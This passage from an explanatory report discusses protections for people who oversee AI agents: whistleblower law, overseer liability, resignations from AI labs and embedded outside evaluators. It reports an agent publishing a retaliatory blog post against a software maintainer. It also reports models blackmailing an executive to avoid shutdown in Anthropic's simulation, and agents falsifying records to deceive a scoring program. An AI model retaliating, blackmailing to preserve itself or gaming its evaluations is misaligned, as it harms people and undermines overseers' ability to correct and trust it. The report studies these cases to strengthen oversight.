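*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) was more helpful to people in such jobs. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage securities and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant it, and UBS later dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. It is enough that the employee's report contributed to the decision, unless the employer shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A manager who moves an overseer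 to a quieter post, thinking they would be happier there, could therefore still break the law. In 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial in Murray's case over a different part of the jury's instructions.

### Personal liability

Overseers can also get into trouble for saying too little. *Compliance Officers* (Martin, 2015) describes how chief compliance officers had come to fear that regulators would punish them for other people's violations. Martin found little evidence that federal regulators intended to do so, but no clear rule prevented it. Under US securities law, the SEC can penalise someone who fails to supervise a person who breaks the rules. Working in compliance does not in itself make someone a supervisor. The SEC looks for signs such as the power to hire, reward or punish people and the power to stop illegal conduct.

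That last sign matters to anyone who can pause an AI agent. The rule covers brokers and dealers, so it wouldn't apply to the insurer, but the same reasoning could extend to other kinds of firms. The more authority a firm gives its overseers, the easier it is to argue that they were responsible for what they failed to stop.

Thomas Haider, former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, paid $250,000 in a 2017 settlement and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at such companies. He admitted failing to cut off specific outlets after receiving strong evidence that they were helping to defraud customers. He had the authority to act and did not use it, which is a much better reason for a penalty than the occurrence of fraud alone.

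Liability for staying silent can make an overseer more willing to report. In the earlier example, silence was worth $95,000 to the overseer, while reporting was worth only $20,000 because it avoided a 0.2 chance of losing $100,000. A fine the size of Haider's would raise the loss to $350,000 and the value of reporting to $70,000, which is still less than silence is worth. If second checks also raised the chance of discovery to 0.5, reporting would be worth $175,000, which is more than silence is worth. So a fine may do little unless somebody checks the overseer's work.

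But if a regulator fines overseers for every serious fault, whether or not they reported it, the fine gives them no reason to report. It also encourages them to refuse the power to pause, to avoid looking where they might find something, and to send the committee so many warnings that one is bound to cover whatever goes wrong. Good candidates may also turn the job down. Martin concludes that compliance officers should answer for their own illegal acts, and for other people's only if they truly supervise those people. Otherwise the penalty for poor work should be losing the job, as it is for other employees. That seems right for overseers of AI agents too, provided they also answer for knowingly hiding a finding.

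### The law for people who work with AI

Ordinary whistleblower laws often protect reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries people about AI is legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the break-in at Hugging Face as an example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an OpenAI employee if they had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government body. Two newer sets of rules and one bill deal with AI directly.

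| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Applied to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Still a bill |
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and colleagues who help them | Employees and independent contractors, including former ones |
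| For which risks | Serious dangers arising from catastrophic risks, and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, substantial and specific dangers to safety, health or national security, and security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Firms that only use agents | No | Yes, where the AI Act places duties on them | Yes |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Unusually, it protects people whose job is to deal with severe risks but not most of their colleagues. An overseer at such a company is probably covered, but an engineer who tells the overseer about a fault may not be. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for a severe risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who has good reason to expect a smaller disaster would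 have to rely on other laws, unless the company had broken SB 53.

The European rules protect many more people. They cover anyone who learns of a breach through their work and has reasonable grounds to believe it is real. Once the person shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. Workers can report firms that use AI, not only those that develop it. For example, the AI Act generally bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, so a claims handler could report an agent that does this. But the EU has postponed most of the duties on firms that use high-risk systems, so there are fewer breaches to report for now. The rules also don't protect people who report a danger that breaks no rule.

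The U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would fill much of that gap. It covers dangers from the "development, deployment, or use" of AI, and its definition of an employer includes almost any business that pays someone for work. It protects reports to regulators and Congress, and also reports to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate, which would avoid the problem in *Digital Realty*. A successful claimant would get their job back with double back pay, and a firm could not use an employment contract to force the dispute into arbitration. However, the bill excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, so a firm might argue that the bill doesn't cover an agent bundled with its office software. It also doesn't mention people whose job is to report, so courts might have to settle that point again.

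Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in the Senate on 15 May 2025, and it was referred to a committee that day. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no later step, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have backed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider its best chance of a vote. A separate House bill from October 2026 would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). It would cover many firms that use agents, but the commission has limited power over insurers, which the states regulate.

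None of these would clearly protect the overseer who found the 45 wrongly refused customers. The insurer isn't a frontier developer, the European high-risk list doesn't mention water-damage claims, and an unpaid claim is neither a danger to public safety nor, in most cases, a breach of federal law. State law may help. California, for example, protects an overseer who reasonably believes the refusals break the state's insurance rules, even though reporting is their job. Elsewhere, the overseer may have little protection beyond their contract with the insurer.

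A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to establish why someone was fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If the company had needed an independent committee's approval to dismiss her, the committee would at least have examined the evidence first.

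### Leaving instead of speaking inside

An employee who disagrees with a firm can speak up or leave. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these choices "voice" and "exit", and noted that the people who care most about quality often leave first, which weakens the criticism from those who stay. Two well-known departures in autumn 2026 partly fit this pattern.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was resigning and leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who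 leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that, in his personal view, Coxon was correct about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

David Robinson's work at OpenAI was closer to an overseer's. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that the company moves too quickly from launch to launch to take enough care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to learning by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues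 to improve its safety measures. Robinson also criticised the company in a public radio interview presented by Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

None of these accounts alleges that either company retaliated against the man who left. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. It adds that TechCrunch, its source, reported no connection with Robinson's resignation. Both men objected to the direction of a whole company, which an internal channel is poorly suited to change. The people who run a hotline can establish that a manager hid a test result, but they can't decide that the firm should release fewer models.

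Public departures can draw outside attention, but the person who leaves loses access to the logs and meetings, and the firm may choose a replacement who is less likely to object. Leaving can also be expensive. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The insurer's committee should treat an overseer's resignation as evidence about how oversight is working, and its chair should interview everyone who leaves the office. If two of the five reviewers leave within a year and both mention the same director, that may point to a problem that the number of findings would not reveal.

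### Agents that act against reviewers

There is at least one reported case of an AI agent retaliating against a person. In February 2026 an agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the proposal because the project wanted a person to be responsible for such contributions. According to Shambaugh, the agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's anonymous operator later said that they hadn't ordered the attack, a claim that is hard to verify. The post did little lasting damage, partly because Shambaugh explained publicly what had happened.

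The more alarming cases come from simulations. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so about as often. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The experiment shows that models could blackmail someone under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often an agent in an office would try it.

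The agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records to deceive a scoring program, which is different from attacking a person. At the insurer, a manager is more likely to use an agent against an overseer than an agent is to attack one on its own. In a few minutes, an agent could search three years of an overseer's emails for mistakes and draft a persuasive complaint, which would once have taken a resentful manager several weekends. The same precautions help against both dangers. The claims agents should not be able to access personnel files or the oversight office's mail, or to publish anything. Pausing an agent should also stop its outgoing messages, except those a person has approved.

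### Clauses a firm can adopt

The insurer already needs its committee's approval to dismiss or transfer an overseer who signed a critical finding in the past year. It could extend that protection with clauses like these:

- The committee must approve in advance any lower rating, smaller bonus, loss of duties or exclusion from regular meetings that affects such an overseer, and any cut to the office's budget.
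- The manager who wants the step must show clearly that they would have taken it without the finding.
- The protection applies although reporting is the overseer's job, and although the overseer reported only inside the firm.
- Anyone who gives overseers information gets the same protection, including contractors and people who have left. It covers honest mistakes but not knowing lies.
- The firm pays the legal costs of an overseer who acted in good faith, but not of one who hid a finding.
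- No contract may stop an overseer from speaking to a regulator, or take away shares they have earned because they criticised the firm.
- The firm disciplines managers and colleagues who retaliate, and tells the person who complained that it has acted.

The engineer's case needs more care, because the committee can't review the engineer's appraisal without revealing that the engineer talked. Human resources could send the oversight office the ratings of everyone in the claims department each year. The office would compare them with its own confidential list of interviews and give the committee only totals. Suppose 12% of the department's staff received a lower rating than the year before, but 8 of the 20 people who had spoken to overseers did. If speaking made no difference, 8 or more of those 20 would receive lower ratings by chance about once in 700 times. People who talk to overseers may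 differ from their colleagues in other ways, so this wouldn't prove retaliation, but the committee would have good reason to order an outside review of every lowered rating in the department.

Overseers could abuse these clauses. One who expects a poor appraisal might rush out a critical finding to gain a year's protection. To guard against this, the committee can ask for dated evidence of problems with the overseer's work. The lower rating can stand if the head of oversight recorded missed deadlines in March and the finding arrived in May, but it should not stand if the first complaint about the overseer's work is dated the week after the finding.

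## Outside assessors and regulators' delegates inside the firm

The insurer's overseers depend on the insurer for their income, and their contracts can't completely change that. A firm can also let in embedded assessors, who work inside the firm to examine it but are employed by an outside body. Ideally, they see the logs and hear the conversations as insiders would, but can report bad news without risking their jobs. Banks and aircraft makers tried versions of this long before AI companies did, with mixed results.

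### Examiners inside the bank

Large American banks have government examiners working in their offices all year. The regulator hires, pays and promotes them, and the bank can't remove them.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 report found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and were also afraid to contradict their own superiors. Teams spent a lot of time seeking agreement, which tended to weaken their findings. One employee told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim relied on interviews, so the report can't show how many problems examiners let pass. But it suggests that employing examiners outside the firm is of limited help if their own employer doesn't want bad news either.

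Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and lost her job seven months later. She says her superiors pressed her to change her conclusion that the bank had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts public in 2014. In one recording, made just after examiners had questioned Goldman about a deal, a colleague worried that pushing harder might discourage the bank from volunteering information. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had dismissed her for her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was not a law or regulation, and did not settle who was right.

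Regulators often try to prevent capture by rotating examiners. The best-known study of rotation in bank supervision (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares how state and federal supervisors treated the same banks, using the fixed schedule on which they take turns examining many state-chartered banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient, so the federal supervisors' strictness was probably justified. The study found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. It doesn't show what happens when one examiner replaces another from the same agency, but it suggests that who employs an examiner can matter a great deal even when the rules are identical.

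### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some employees of manufacturers approve designs on its behalf. These delegates know the aircraft well, but they work for the company whose designs they approve.

In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A House of Representatives committee published these figures in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The committee also found that several delegates knew about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to a fault in the flight-control system later implicated in the crashes. None of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. The survey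 didn't measure how often pressure changed a decision, but it was a clear warning two years before the first crash.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA now approves each delegate, delegates can talk to FAA staff directly, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a fine. An expert panel set up at Congress's request reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference. Boeing could still retaliate against delegates, though, particularly through their salaries and decisions about whom to lay off first.

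### METR at Anthropic

AI companies have borrowed more from the banks than from Boeing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators wanted to work inside the companies. Until recently, they usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Such tests miss anything the model does inside the company beforehand and reveal little about the company's own monitoring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so testing a finished product could not have caught them.

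On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company did this because it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, some of which would help criminals or competitors. The assessors are to see that information and tell the public their conclusions. The company compares them to resident bank examiners. The team has six members, who use company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions in certain narrow categories, and that METR may comment on the redactions.

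Even without a veto, a company can remove much of an assessor's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information. The report states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but have to take METR's word for what it showed.

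METR publishes findings that are unfavorable to the companies it reviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An employee could have reached the same view, but would probably have found it much harder to publish.

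### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would also bring in assessors with employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed subject to assess. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

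Apollo is examining whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is checking how good OpenAI's internal tests for deception and cheating are. Goodfire studies what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

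The terms differ quite a lot.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, data and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can keep from the public | Information in narrow categories, though anything non-public in the November study | Confidential information, and what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
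| What the assessor can say about the gaps | Whether redactions affected its findings | How the limits affect its conclusions | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused and what difference this made |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may work inside the company and decides on any request for more access. If Transluce disagrees with a decision, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete findings, including those on internal models. This is a valuable safeguard, because Transluce may not publish its results on internal models. But that ban covers the kind of model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

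Apollo's rule about conversations is also awkward. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. A company can reasonably want to keep office gossip out of a public report. But at the insurer, only an interview with an engineer revealed why someone had changed the agents' instructions in March. Under Apollo's rule, an outside assessor could publish the change but not the reason, unless the insurer agreed or another source, such as an email, confirmed it.

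Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks that OpenAI chose good assessors and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but that it has not kept Altman's promise. Early evidence from the pilot supports him. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the work and that Apollo might therefore be unable to answer its main questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. Apollo used that right in the first month, which is encouraging, but the limits it reported are a bad sign for its access.

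### Who the assessors depend on

In September 2026 the writer SE Gyges argued that the assessors have social ties to the companies, that there are too few of them, and that they have no authority the company can't take back. The third criticism is the most serious. A regulator can punish a bank that shuts out an examiner, but if Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew an assessor's access, the assessor could complain in public but would have to leave. The assessors also can't order a company to pause a model.

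The small number of assessors is hard to defend except as a start. Six people can examine one question thoroughly, as METR's November reports show, but they can't follow everything a large AI company does. Adding assessors quickly isn't simple, because most people who understand these models well work for the companies or used to.

This shortage also explains many of the social ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces how wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about the same ties if the companies sold oil or tobacco. He doesn't show that any report was too lenient, but he argues that public trust depends on how the structure looks to a reasonable outsider, which is METR's own test for a conflict of interest.

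METR says it is funded mainly by donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and can't accept gifts made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. It does use large amounts of free computing from AI companies. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides desks. These rules are stricter than those most company auditors follow, but the assessors still depend on the companies to invite them back.

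The Hugging Face investigators conceded that this need influenced their report, and it had affected METR's earlier work too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies. METR offered them a way to leave the pilot quietly and contested relatively few redactions. It also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Most of these choices are reasonable individually, but the report would be of little help to a reader who wants to know which company is the most careless.

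An assessor with few clients risks a larger share of its work when it writes a harsh report. Suppose such a report has a 30% chance of stopping the company from inviting the assessor back. An assessor that divides its work equally between two companies can expect to lose 15% of its work, while one that divides it equally among twenty can expect to lose 1.5%. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so their assessors will stay closer to having two clients than twenty. Having many clients doesn't always remove the pressure, though. Arthur Andersen had thousands, but Enron was still enormously important to the people who audited it.

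Goodfire's position is harder to assess. Mowshowitz writes that its role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Bak-Coleman (2026) adds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire may well be a useful adviser that helps OpenAI find faults in its models, but it is a poor choice to tell the public whether OpenAI is safe.

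### Rules for independence

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on 18 September, signed by more than 100 people. According to the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a company that builds frontier AI should not own or govern its assessors, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. The company should also host several assessing organisations and let them say where they disagree. The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which includes a checklist for assessors to complete.

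Bak-Coleman found gaps in that checklist. It covers whether anyone on the team works for the company at the same time, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. One person who worked on METR's November study was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. A less careful assessor could have given the same answer and disclosed nothing more. Scientific journals have dealt with this problem for years. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests in the 48 months before they submit a paper.

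*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger rules. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period. It also proposes finding ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and creating a body to inspect auditors, like the one that has inspected US accounting firms since the scandals of the early 2000s. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the co-authors, so the proposal comes partly from organisations that would gain work from it, though it would also subject them to stricter rules than they face now.

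The paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice in AI. The paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers is the second, which relies less on what the company says. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues say the third and fourth aren't feasible yet. If they are right, nobody working inside Anthropic or OpenAI today can promise that the company has not misled them.

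It is also unclear whether anyone can audit AI safety yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute, and that a model may simply have learned to do well on the tests. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Until better methods exist, she wants companies to show their evidence so that others can argue about it. The redactions in METR's November study are therefore a bigger problem than they would be in an ordinary audit. An accountant can keep a client's invoices confidential because other accountants agree on how to read invoices, whereas METR says that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

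*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear routes for raising urgent concerns. A six-week pilot falls well short of that, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Promises and laws

All these arrangements began as promises. On 29 September 2026 the White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in independent outside auditors or evaluators. A committee of independent directors is supposed to oversee the findings and the company's response. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not saying who may carry out the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep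 the promise by choosing a friendly assessor. The accord does leave these questions open, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from a rule that required accreditation.

A law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act could make the pledge a legal duty, but only if it also settles Desai's questions. Existing rules don't give outside assessors a position inside the company that the company can't revoke. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing their models, but doesn't require them to involve any. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for signatories to have independent outsiders test their most capable models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified tester.

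Without such a right, AI assessors are in a weaker position than bank examiners. The examiners at Goldman worked for an agency with legal powers over the bank, and by Segarra's account some of them still worried about losing the bank's cooperation. An AI assessor has the same worry, and its only recourse is publicity. The companies also decide what to do with the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

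### What the insurer could copy

An ordinary firm has less to hide from competitors than an AI developer, and it has far more outside assessors to choose from. The insurer could bring in two assessors for six weeks a year and give them the same access to logs, transcripts and staff as its own overseers. If each charged $2,000 a day, an invented figure, the 30 working days would cost $120,000. The outside reviewer the committee already uses to plant faults and trace findings could lead the visit.

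The committee of non-executive directors should sign the contract and commit to three visits from the start. Otherwise, if the first report was harsh, the chief executive could praise it and then say there was no money for a second. The assessors would spend half their time on the committee's questions and half on whatever they thought worth examining. OpenAI's assessors can set priorities only within an agreed subject. That limit is reasonable for a company protecting trade secrets, but a poor one for an insurer that doesn't know where its faults are.

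The insurer can be stricter than AEF-1 about conflicts at almost no cost. It could ask each assessor about any jobs, consulting work, shares and job offers that they or their close relatives have had in the past four years. The questions should cover ties to the insurer, its competitors and the vendor that supplies the agents. The insurer should agree not to hire the assessors for two years after their last visit.

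The committee would receive the whole report. If the insurer shares it with its regulator or a large customer, it may remove personal data and security details, but it should list what it removed and let the assessors say whether the removals change the overall impression the report gives. The insurer should not copy the rule requiring the company to confirm what staff say. The assessors can protect an engineer by leaving out the engineer's name and reporting what several people told them, or by looking for a document that shows the same thing.

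Several insurers could go further by paying into a common fund at a trade association, which would assign assessors by lot, much as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. No insurer could then reward a lenient assessor with another contract. Competitors would have to trust the assessors with each other's claims data, and the association would need some directors from outside the claims business. This would take longer to set up than a single contract, but it would address the assessors' dependence on the client, which six outside assessors can't solve by themselves.

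PocketOS could not afford any of this. A firm that small could still read what METR and others publish about the model inside its coding agent, but it wouldn't learn from those reports whether the agent could use a stray access token to delete its database.

Visits also leave long gaps. If a fault like the one with the blurred photographs began the day after the assessors left, and nobody else was looking, it would run for 46 weeks before they returned. At 135 wrongful refusals a quarter, that is nearly 480 customers. The claims handlers might notice much sooner, but they are more likely to mention it to an overseer they meet every week than to an assessor they see once a year. Even if the assessors find a fault on their first morning, they will still need an overseer on duty with the power to pause the agents.
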